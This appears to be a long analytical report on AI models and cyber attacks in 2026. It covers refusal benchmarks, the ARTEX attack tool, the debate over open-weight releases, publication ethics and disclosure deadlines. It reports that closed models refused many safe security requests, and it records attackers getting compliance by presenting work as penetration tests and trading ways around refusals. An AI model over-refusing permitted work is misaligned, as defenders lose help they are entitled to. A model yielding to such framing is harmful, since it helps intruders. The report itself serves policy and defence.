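Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, even harmless ones. They refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests. Of the three open-weight models, MiMo refused ten of its 1,290 requests, DeepSeek refused five and GLM-5.3 refused none. These three models completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically.

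The researchers scored each model by adding the share of safe requests it accepted to the share of risky requests it refused, then subtracting one, so a perfect model would score 1. A crude rule that allows explanations and refuses everything else would score 0.733, higher than any model scored. GPT-6 Astra came closest, at 0.724, by doing almost exactly what the rule prescribes.

The two remaining closed models refused less often but were poor at distinguishing riskier requests from safer ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safer proofs of concept and 13% of the riskier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer ones (93%) than the riskier ones (76%). In 12 cases, one of these two models produced a working proof of concept or exploit before refusing.

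Filters on the provider's servers, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Even a much better filter would therefore affect only people who use the provider's service.

Current filters also push some defenders towards open models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a team whose security requests Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused. The team compares its experience to Hugging Face's during the July break-in. Strict filters may still keep attackers away from the most capable models, but they hinder defenders when they block ordinary security scans.

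### An open attack tool

What a publication adds is harder to measure outside a test. If attacks rise after someone publishes an exploit, the exploit may be the cause, but so may the announcement of the flaw or the release of a patch, since attackers can learn where to look from those too. The same problem applies to attack tools, though the evidence for one tool from 2026 is clearer than for most.

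ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands. The developer published the program in July 2026, saying it was for authorised tests. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

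The FBI connects the tool to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. It also cites an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, in which the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 accounts. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but by then other people had copied it and a commercial version was available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible from the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. ARTEX clearly remained widely available, but the count is a poor measure of crime because security researchers and authorised testers also run the tool, and news of the attacks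 may have drawn them to it.

The FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) seem to disagree about how much such tools add. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. Yet the NCSC also credits them with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little.

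A skilled intruder could already do everything ARTEX does, but not to hundreds of organisations in the same week. A beginner could do much less of it without the tool. ARTEX therefore makes few new attacks possible but adds considerably to the number that take place.

The marginal risk of ARTEX alone is smaller than that of all such tools together. The NCSC named five others and remarked that tools come and go. If the developer had never published ARTEX, some of its users would presumably have used one of the others instead.

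### Attackers mostly used ready-made models

ARTEX has no model of its own and sends requests to whichever model the user chooses, open or closed. The FBI analysed installations under attackers' control and found that these installations mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, fairly capable and apparently comply with requests when the user presents the work as a penetration test.

Some attackers steal access to models instead. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports an Amazon investigation into groups that used ARTEX to steal keys for AI services. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the models they needed to find more keys. In a separate case, the incident response company Arete found that commercial AI tools had helped an attacker breach FortiGate devices at a scale that would normally take a larger group.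 Arete stressed that the tools did not replace technical skill.

None of these accounts describes an attacker who fine-tuned a model first. The attackers skipped the training step in the four-step route from a published dataset to a break-in and used models as their developers supplied them. This fits the training experiments, in which retries and better general models often helped more than extra security data. Because the attackers skipped that step, restricting training data would not have stopped these attacks, except perhaps by making the original models less capable.

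The evidence is still too limited to conclude that attackers rarely fine-tune. Investigators could see which models ARTEX was using because they had found installations that attackers had left unprotected. An attacker careful enough to train a model privately would probably also hide the control panel. A victim's records may show which commands arrived, but not how the model that wrote them was trained.

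Criminals sell AI models to one another. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, published shortly after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, describes a trade in purpose-built malicious models, instructions for getting around refusals, and stolen keys. A seller who advertises a purpose-built model may have fine-tuned one, or may be passing requests to an ordinary model with special instructions. A buyer would struggle to tell the difference, so an advertisement is weak evidence of fine-tuning.

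Open weights reduce the need for these services. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware groups at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own versions. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had seen hackers discussing the model on Russian-language forums, said much of the AI-written malware and exploit code found in real attacks was not very good. He thought attackers' skill at using AI had not caught up with their enthusiasm.

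Fine-tuning may matter sooner for fraud than for computer break-ins. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects fine-tuned open-weight models to conduct long romance and investment scams in convincing everyday language, with little human supervision. This forecast is plausible because a scammer with a large archive of old conversations already has the examples needed to train a model to imitate them.

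### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed the rise on attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

Officials had sounded less certain three weeks earlier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that they pointed to a surge in the number of flaws that software companies were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC may have received more incident reports in those three weeks. The two statements also concern different things, since most of the AI-assisted attacks did not depend on newly discovered flaws.

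The NCSC said none of the weaknesses attackers were using was new. Its examples include a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, which an AI agent can find in minutes after people have overlooked them for years. The FBI's public warning of 5 December 2026, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, similarly describes attackers who combined several minor configuration mistakes to gain control, guessed passwords, and misused accounts that belong to software instead of people. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.)

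Datasets and benchmarks such as CyberGym mostly concern flaws in code, and training a model on them might make it better at writing exploits for a browser or an operating system. The autumn attackers, however, mainly needed an agent that could keep searching, use ordinary tools and try again after a failure. A general-purpose model can learn these skills from other kinds of work, so it is hard to attribute much of the rise to published exploit research.

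The NCSC partly anticipated this pattern in an earlier forecast. The agency considered it almost certain that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. But it expected the most important development to be AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws, which has so far played a smaller part in the attacks the NCSC describes.

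Nobody has published a good count of the attacks. The FBI's December warning named no victims and gave no total. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, also without a figure. ThreatRoundup reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked one group's use of ARTEX to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations, and that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents.

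ARTEX may also be over-represented in what investigators see, because it produces a lot of traffic and sometimes leaves its name in the victim's records. A quieter tool might be just as common and much harder to notice. Even so, British and American agencies independently reported more AI-assisted attacks at about the same time, and better detection alone seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

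### The argument over GLM-5.3

Nathan Lambert had argued since April that people were exaggerating the danger of open-weight models. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he granted that an open model with Mythos-level hacking skills was a more serious prospect than the more hypothetical risks behind earlier scares. But he thought open models were better at keeping up on benchmarks than at working reliably as agents in varied situations.

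The release of GLM-5.3 seemed to offer a test, because the model scored close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. On 6 October, a week after Anthropic published its warning about GLM-5.3, Lambert pointed out that the weights had been public for more than a month and that there was little public evidence of any great change. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought security incidents would have increased, with existing trends accelerating but no sudden jump in risk.

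Then, in October, a run of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October", emerged in widely used software, and a huge theft hit the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In a podcast on 25 October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong. Five days later, Lambert partly revised his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

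Lambert still stood by most of the argument but said he was nervous about it, and acknowledged that he was not a security expert. He now thought the word "fine" understated the cost and effort of finding and repairing so many flaws. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. He thought the important distinction was between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and he saw no sign of such failures.

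Lambert says some critics replied that the frontier AI community had never predicted a "true disaster". He answered with statements from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", which supports Lambert's complaint. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", a much weaker claim that a few quiet weeks could hardly refute.

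Lambert also pointed to Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox to show that an exploit is only one step in an attack, because the attacker must still build a malicious website and get people to visit it. But getting someone to click a link is one of the easier parts of an intrusion, so the example supports his case less than he suggests.

A bigger weakness in his comparison between April and August is that defenders had a head start by August. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, they had already had more than four months to use Mythos Preview and other strong models to find and repair flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same skills before defenders had done any of that work. The relatively quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release may therefore be partly a result of the head start, and they aren't evidence of what would have happened without it.

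Others drew different conclusions from the spread of open models. Saxe considered GLM-5.2 a greater emergency than Mythos, and wanted the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to the best closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interpreted a June warning from the security agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that governments could no longer confine these skills to well-meaning users. Lambert thinks open models provide some balance between attack and defence, and the defenders who turned to them after closed models refused to help are evidence for that view.

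### Why missing attribution proves little

Lambert was probably right on 6 October that there was little public evidence, but the attacks had already begun. The FBI's November alert dates the abuse of ARTEX to August, and the NCSC's statement later that month dates the wider rise to September. Official confirmation took two or three months, so a lack of reported attacks in the five or six weeks after a model's release was weak evidence that none were happening.

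Investigators may also never learn which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it privately. Suppose investigators can publicly identify the model in 5% of serious attacks. If attackers had used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks, the chance that investigators would publicly link none of them to it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With fifty attacks, the chance falls to 8%. The lack of any public attribution would then be fairly good evidence against widespread use but almost no evidence against occasional use. If investigators could identify the model in only 1% of attacks, the chance that all fifty would go unattributed would be about 60%.

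The same uncertainty is a reason for caution about blaming GLM-5.3, or AI in general, when systems fail. In mid-November, a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several large banks just as the FBI published its alert about ARTEX. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting the tool to any of the outages, and several had ordinary technical causes.

It is unclear whether the release of GLM-5.3's weights contributed to the rise since September. The rise closely followed the release, but ARTEX had appeared only weeks earlier, and the attackers whose installations the FBI examined mostly preferred DeepSeek. Even a confirmed attack using GLM-5.3 would leave the marginal risk of the release uncertain, because an ARTEX user who could not get GLM-5.3 could have connected another model.

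## How researchers decide what to publish

The developer of ARTEX withdrew it too late to stop it spreading. Researchers who build attack tools or training data have to weigh the risk of misuse before they publish, usually without knowing what attackers will do. Those who explain their reasoning usually do so in an ethics section at the end of the paper.

### What researchers write about misuse

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed how researchers justify building AI agents that break into computer systems. The first version, from June 2025, covered 15 prototypes. Thirteen of the papers mentioned ethics and ten released code or other material, but only one mentioned an ethics board. In 60% of them, the researchers argued that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI.

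Happe and Cito also noticed that some researchers made strong claims in their results and modest ones in their ethics sections. One example was the paper on Incalmo, an agent for attacking networks of several computers. Both claims can be true, because a test network is easier to attack than a defended one. But readers need to know which claim the researchers relied on when they decided to publish, since a tool that impresses reviewers will probably interest criminals too.

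In 2026, the pair expanded the review to 54 papers.

| What the paper reports | Papers (of 54) |
|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment itself safe | 49 |
| The possibility of misuse | 31 |
| Both good and bad consequences | 24 |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 |
| At least one concrete measure against misuse | 8 |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 4 |
| A warning that better models would make the agent more dangerous | 2 |

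Most researchers took care to contain their agent during experiments, but few addressed the risk that people might download and misuse it. In eight papers, researchers took a concrete measure by reporting a flaw to the software's maker, restricting access to their code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

Of the 54 papers in the review, 21 released their code and six others printed the attack prompts. Only four said they had withheld or restricted code for security reasons, and 23 did not mention availability. Some of those 23 may also have kept their code private out of caution, so the true number is probably higher. Most researchers who released code or prompts knew it could be misused, since 19 of their 27 papers mentioned misuse, compared with 12 of the other 27. The review excludes benchmarks and programs that only solve CTFs, and its figures may not hold for datasets.

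### Withholding the details or releasing everything

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 publicly known flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13 within five attempts when given descriptions of the flaws, but only one without the descriptions. The other nine models exploited none. At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish their prompt, though they offered to share it with people who asked.

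The same group had withheld the detailed steps behind *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024). They judged that a full release would do more harm than good, and wrote that security researchers commonly give defenders time to act by describing a method without releasing the code.

Withholding the prompt probably did very little to prevent misuse. The agent was 91 lines of code built on a public framework, and the paper lists its tools and says the prompt told the agent to be creative and keep trying. A competent programmer could have written a substitute. The need for GPT-4 was a greater obstacle to misuse, because it was the only model that worked and OpenAI could monitor its use.

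Secrecy also made the result harder to verify. The agent could search the web, so some of its 13 successes may have come from exploits that other people had posted online. Outsiders would need the prompt and the records of each attempt to check this.

The Stanford paper *Cybench* released everything, including its agent and a script that solves each of the 40 tasks. It compares the agent to Metasploit, an open-source attack program that professional testers rely on even though criminals can use it too. It also cites an argument that restrictions hurt law-abiding people more than criminals, who can buy equivalent tools on black markets. Its other reasons for publishing are that governments need evidence about AI's abilities and other scientists need to be able to reproduce the work.

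The case for publishing to provide evidence and allow reproduction has held up well. OpenAI used Cybench in its study of gpt-oss, as did the Princeton-led group that tested improvements requiring little compute, and neither could have done so with only a description of the tasks. Cybench also included solution scripts, which aren't needed to reproduce a test, but these gave away little because the competition organisers had already posted detailed write-ups.

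The comparison with Metasploit is weaker because Metasploit contains a fixed collection of attacks, whereas an agent becomes more capable whenever its user connects a better model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that the success rate of one published agent rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models, an improvement its developers did not control.

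The Stanford researchers also justified releasing Cybench by pointing to the weakness of the agents available in 2024. The best model solved seven of the 40 tasks in a single attempt at each, and none that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Their ethics statement matched these results, which makes it more honest than the inconsistent statements that Happe and Cito found. But agents are no longer that weak, and the release can't be undone. The researchers did acknowledge that agents might soon surpass older tools, and that publishing Cybench could hasten this.

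### "Attackers already have this"

Finally, the Stanford researchers argued that Cybench added minimal risk because others had already released similar work, such as an agent that Happe and Cito published in 2023. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) uses the same argument to defend the release of another agent. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which tests how well models analyse security incidents, cites the CTF benchmarks and attack agents already available.

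Each statement may have been accurate at the time, but each release also gave the next team a reason to publish. The argument for publishing is most convincing when the same material is already public, as with the Cybench challenges. Even then, a dataset can save attackers the work of getting old exercises to run.

If earlier work is merely similar, researchers need to consider how much better the new work is. They usually report this in their results, where they compare their agent with previous ones to show improvement. An agent that solves twice as many tasks as any public alternative may be a valuable contribution to science, but its developers can't claim that attackers already have an equivalent.

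*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals* adds that such tools are easy to build. If so, defenders can build their own and gain less from a release. A release then benefits those who would never have built one, including small organisations and unskilled criminals. Small organisations have a real need for these tools, because human testers are expensive and cannot work continuously, and many organisations have no access to commercial AI testers. But criminals can also benefit, as they did from ARTEX.

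The argument that defenders must prepare is a stronger reason to publish findings than to publish code. Fang and colleagues warned people about GPT-4 without publishing their prompt. Defenders who want to attack their own systems need a working tool, but other defenders need advice, which 37 of the 54 papers did not offer.

### OpenAI's middle course

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues considered whether describing their training would help attackers. They decided that general statements, such as saying they had used reinforcement learning with web browsing, would reveal so little that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk. They did not release the weights of the models they had trained.

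Publishing the outline but withholding the trained weights seems a good choice. Another developer can use the outline to plan a similar safety test, but would still need its own data, software and expertise. The weights would have given the finished capability to people who have none of those.

The drawback is that readers have to trust that OpenAI made a serious effort. Poor training would also have produced a reassuring result, and OpenAI wanted to release the model. METR's confidential review reduced this problem but did not solve it. A university group could try something similar by showing conference reviewers files that it does not publish.

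### Deadlines for single flaws

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about when to reveal flaws in other people's software. Supporters of full disclosure published immediately, to force companies to act. Companies preferred private reports with no deadline for publication. Coordinated disclosure is the compromise: researchers report the flaw privately but set a deadline for publishing it, so the company can't ignore the report indefinitely.

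Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-known deadlines. From 2021 it gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw. If they did, it waited up to 30 more days before publishing the details, so that users could install the update. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also name the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

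Google ended the 90+30 rule on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Exceptions include flaws that attackers are already using.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI makes attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate over each one.

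The companies that receive most of these reports warned that shortening the deadline immediately would expose flaws they had not yet fixed, and might lead them to fix the flaws Google found before more serious ones. Companies that could not meet the new deadline might also stop trying. Google is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

Three days later, Anthropic also announced shorter deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports made from 1 January 2027, its 90-day deadline falls to 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for others. The company gives the same main reason, that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

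After a patch is released, Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, before it publishes full technical details, while Google sees no value in waiting. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports Google's view when it comes to capable attackers. But turning a fix into an exploit cost about $1,000, while a published explanation is free, so Anthropic's delay may protect some users who are slow to update from opportunistic attackers.

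Shorter deadlines work only if developers can repair flaws faster. Happe, Cito and Wachter cite figures from Mozilla, which made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Smaller projects have fewer people to fix flaws. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool found in billions of devices, stopped paying for bug reports in early 2026 after a flood of false ones written by AI. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones. Anthropic says it will suggest a fix where it can and agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

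Platforms also have to decide how to handle exploit code that users post. In March 2021, the code-hosting site GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a proof-of-concept exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software that attackers were already exploiting. Many researchers objected. That June, GitHub adopted a policy that explicitly allows exploits and other dual-use security research. The policy bars using the site to deliver attacks and lets GitHub restrict material contributing to widespread harm in an ongoing campaign. Unlike Hugging Face's rule about what a model is designed for, this exception depends on what attackers are doing, which is easier to establish than a developer's intentions.

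### Why a dataset has no fix date

A 90-day disclosure deadline gives developers time to repair a flaw before researchers publish its details. The same delay wouldn't offer equivalent protection for a dataset that teaches a model to write exploits, because the model could apply that skill just as well to new flaws.

Happe and colleagues make the same distinction between an exploit and an agent. Someone who writes an exploit can notify the maker of the vulnerable software and wait for a patch. Building an agent is more like teaching students to test systems, because nobody knows in advance which targets the agent will attack, so there is nobody to notify.

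A model can learn to attack software from a dataset even if every flaw in the dataset went through coordinated disclosure. Developers have repaired the flaws in CyberGym, for example, which protects those programs, but a model trained on the examples could still learn to attack other software.

Fixing flaws before publication can work when a dataset targets specific products. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies hidden instructions that hijack AI agents only when a certain condition is met. The researchers are withholding the dataset until every affected company has had the usual time to respond.

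Disclosure can also work for weaknesses in a closed model's safeguards, because the provider can change those safeguards. Researchers seldom report such weaknesses to providers. Nine of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's review described getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the provider. Happe and Cito propose making such reports a normal part of disclosure. Reports would help less with open-weight models, which developers cannot update after release.

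Researchers could still delay releasing a general tool or dataset, but they would need another reason to end the delay. One option is to wait until public tools can do the same thing. Researchers would then have to show, not just claim, that attackers already have an equivalent before releasing their own.

### Partial releases

Researchers can also publish part of their work. The simplest restriction is a gated download, which requires people to accept conditions or identify themselves. This discourages casual users and gives the publisher a record of who took the files. It does not stop people from giving a false name or reposting the data later.

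When material is released only on request, someone decides who gets it. The *Defusing Explosive Prompts* team offers its detector, and a program that generates test cases, to researchers it has vetted. The program produces general templates, but the team does not share finished attacks on the products it tested. Vetting helps most when few people need the material. If a team approved 100 people and each had a 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Each team must also judge applicants itself, which could favour researchers at well-known universities over equally honest ones elsewhere.

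The effect of a delay depends on what happens during it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* is delaying release while companies fix their products. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* planned to release its data and agent once a conference or journal accepted the paper. Peer review may improve a paper, but it does not produce fixes that defenders can install.

Some teams publish their tests but withhold solutions or full attack logs. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tests fake systems that lure AI attackers away from real ones. Its researchers will release their tasks and automatic checks but withhold the reference exploits and the full records of the attacks, because these contain working exploit chains. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), which compares coding agents on penetration tests, includes the test software, detailed results and a few redacted records, but not the full logs.

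Withholding solutions hinders imitation training much more than reinforcement learning. Even without published solutions, a trainer can collect a capable model's successful attempts, as the CTF-Dojo team did. Withholding solutions therefore matters most when the tasks are too hard for the models a trainer can use.

Publishing only redacted samples of a model's attempts limits other researchers relatively little, since they can still run the tasks on their own models, but it prevents them from checking the original attempts for cheating. Irregular had to examine individual runs to find that GLM-5.3 was relying on memorised code, and redacted samples might not have revealed this.

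Researchers working with flaws that aren't public have to withhold more. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses real flaws that its researchers had reported privately. They publish anonymised results but withhold the targets, exploit instructions, patches and raw records. Readers can't use the published results to train a model to write exploits, but they also can't repeat the experiment and can only check the calculations.

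For most exercises, publishing the tasks but withholding the attack records seems a reasonable default. This preserves most of the scientific value and keeps solutions out of the training data of models that researchers will later want to test. Release on request suits collections of working exploits, which a few specialists need and which would do more harm if leaked.

### What conferences require

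Security conferences push researchers to share their work openly. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, which covers one of the field's leading conferences, requires authors to share their datasets, code and other material publicly and permanently. The conference can reject a paper that does not comply, even after conditionally accepting it.

USENIX lets authors withhold material because of licences, confidentiality agreements or ethical concerns, and gives zero-day exploits as an example. They must still share the rest. For its 2026 conference, USENIX also required them to make their material available during review or explain why they could not.

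*ExploitBench* (2026) reproduces instructions for explaining why material has been withheld. Authors may cite the danger of releasing attack methods prematurely, but are encouraged to offer partial, synthetic or redacted versions instead. A team could therefore withhold its attack records and still comply.

Ethics rules vary more. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six conferences, all of which can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Only USENIX and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require every paper to have a separate ethics section. USENIX also expects authors to identify who might be affected, weigh the harms against the benefits, and either reduce the risks or list any that remain. Only USENIX and CCS, another leading conference, ask about misuse of the work, and only in some cases.

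CCS tells authors that approval from a university ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always enough. That makes sense for offensive security, because these boards mainly protect people who take part in research. An experiment in which an agent attacks an isolated test network has no human participants, so a board may have nothing to review even if the finished tool is dangerous.

The combined rules still favour release. Researchers must justify withholding code, but publishing everything automatically satisfies the sharing requirement. The ethics section provides some balance, but Happe and Cito expect that authors will be able to meet most requirements by describing risks without reducing them. They want conferences to ask authors about concrete steps to prevent misuse, the harm they are prepared to accept, release conditions and advice for defenders. Even this modest change would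 make authors state whether their code is available, which 23 of the 54 papers did not do.

Timing is a harder problem because researchers often post a preprint online before a conference has reviewed it, and rejecting the paper later does not withdraw any code released with it. In its rules for 2027, USENIX tells authors to address ethical issues before they start the research, when they can still choose a safer test or decide not to build a tool. However, the conference will not see the work until they have finished it.

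### Dual-use research of concern

Biologists have tried reviewing research at an earlier stage. In the life sciences, "dual-use research of concern" means work whose results someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, the environment or national security. In a famous 2012 case, scientists published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. Restrictions on publication lasted only a few months, but the dispute led to a US funding freeze that ended in 2017 with a new framework for reviewing such research.

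Supporters of extending the category to language models want developers to test for deliberate abuse, bring in independent testers and publish the results with the model. Happe and colleagues apply the idea to offensive security, suggesting that before developers publish a dangerous model, review boards assess how it might spread. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, for example, should stay in an isolated laboratory.

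They also recommend that conferences require a structured assessment of every offensive tool. Authors would compare how much the tool helps defenders and attackers, describe its safeguards, and explain whether they could reverse the release and how easily others could use it.

A separate category for the most dangerous work would spare most researchers a long review. A model trained to attack power stations would need months of review, but a collection of old student exercises would not. The separate category would also take the final decision on publication away from researchers, whose careers benefit from publishing.

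But the comparison with biology has limits. Misusing a biological discovery usually takes a laboratory and specialised skills, while copying an attack agent costs almost nothing, so a review would have to come before the first release. Biology's rules also work largely through government funding, and companies such as Z.ai and OpenAI do not depend on it. A university board could have reviewed Cybench but would have had no authority over GLM-5.3 or ARTEX.

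Boards would also need a workable definition of dangerous. The biological guidelines relied on scientists to judge which disasters were plausible, and had little lasting effect on research, partly because such judgements were hard to apply. Security researchers can at least test whether a model can take over a simulated company network without help, or whether a dataset makes an existing model much better at doing so, and a board could base its definition on the results. It would have to keep updating the threshold, because a freely downloadable model may be able to pass a test a year after only a dangerous research model could.

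## How developers limit training data, fine-tuning and access

An AI developer can limit misuse of its models by leaving security material out of the training data, checking how customers fine-tune models on its servers, and vetting the people who use its most capable models. A developer that publishes its weights has to rely mostly on the choice of training data, because the other two controls work only while people use the developer's servers.

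### Removing security material before release

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It made the model by training Kimi K3, its earlier open-weight model, much further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes this training as reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during the training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security texts in its general training data and security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks.

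Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot also trained a version with the security material left in and compared the two on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code with the program's usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

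| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material left in (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3.

Even so, the small loss may have been enough for Moonshot's purpose. Removing the security material left K3.1 Pro slightly below DeepSeek's model, which anyone could already download, instead of above it. If the test is a fair measure, the release gave attackers no exploit-writing skill that they couldn't already get from another open model, so its marginal risk was low. That conclusion depends on a gap of less than five points in a test that Moonshot designed and ran. Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three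 months, but Maier points out that nobody outside the company can check this.

The test is probably easier than some others. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% therefore doesn't mean it could take over four out of five programs an attacker might choose.

### Why the loss was small

One likely reason is that Moonshot started from Kimi K3, and leaving documents out of later training doesn't erase what a model has already learned from similar ones.

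A bigger reason is probably that general programming teaches much of what an exploit writer needs. Writing exploits requires a model to read unfamiliar code, run tools, interpret errors and keep going for many steps, and Moonshot kept the tasks that train those skills. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly attributed GPT-5.5's hacking ability to better general reasoning. Extra software engineering training did not help in the Cyber-Zero tests, but those tests used a much smaller model from 2025, and its extra training was narrower than Moonshot's.

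Deciding what counts as security material is hard. People learn to write safe programs from bug reports, patches and manuals on memory handling, which also show where unsafe programs go wrong. Filtering out all of this material would make the model worse at programming.

Removing data should work better against dangers that depend on a few rare documents, such as an unpublished laboratory procedure, than against exploit writing. A model that has never seen a particular exploit technique can often work it out by running the program, checking the result and trying again. The same automatic feedback makes it easy to train models to write exploits.

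Finally, allowing three attempts makes the loss look smaller. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that solves 90.5% of tasks in three attempts would solve about 54.4% in one, and a model that solves 81% in three would solve about 42.5% in one. The removal would then have lowered the success rate by about 12 points for an attacker with one chance, compared with 9.5 points for an attacker with three. These assumptions are too simple, because some tasks are much harder than others, but the direction of the effect is right.

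### Whether fine-tuning could restore the skill

Removing training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because further training can quickly undo refusals, whereas a model that never learned a skill has to be taught it.

Further training is possible with public material such as OSS-Fuzz, and GLM-5.3 shows how much it can add. I therefore expect a well-funded group could restore most of what Moonshot removed, although Moonshot's comparison of two models it trained itself can't confirm this.

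The model's size is a more serious obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and training needs considerably more memory than running the model. Most individuals and small criminal groups therefore can't fine-tune it.

Attackers may not need to train the released model. Under the same simple assumptions, it would match the unreleased model's score with four or five attempts at each task instead of three. Paying for two more attempts is far cheaper than retraining a model of this size. Extra attempts wouldn't help with tasks the model can never solve, or with a live target that allows only one attempt.

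Filtering the training data also affects defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also a little worse at confirming which ones are real. Because the filter weakens the model for every user, a hospital can't regain the missing skill by proving its identity. Moonshot could offer vetted defenders the stronger version on its own servers and publish only the weaker version's weights.

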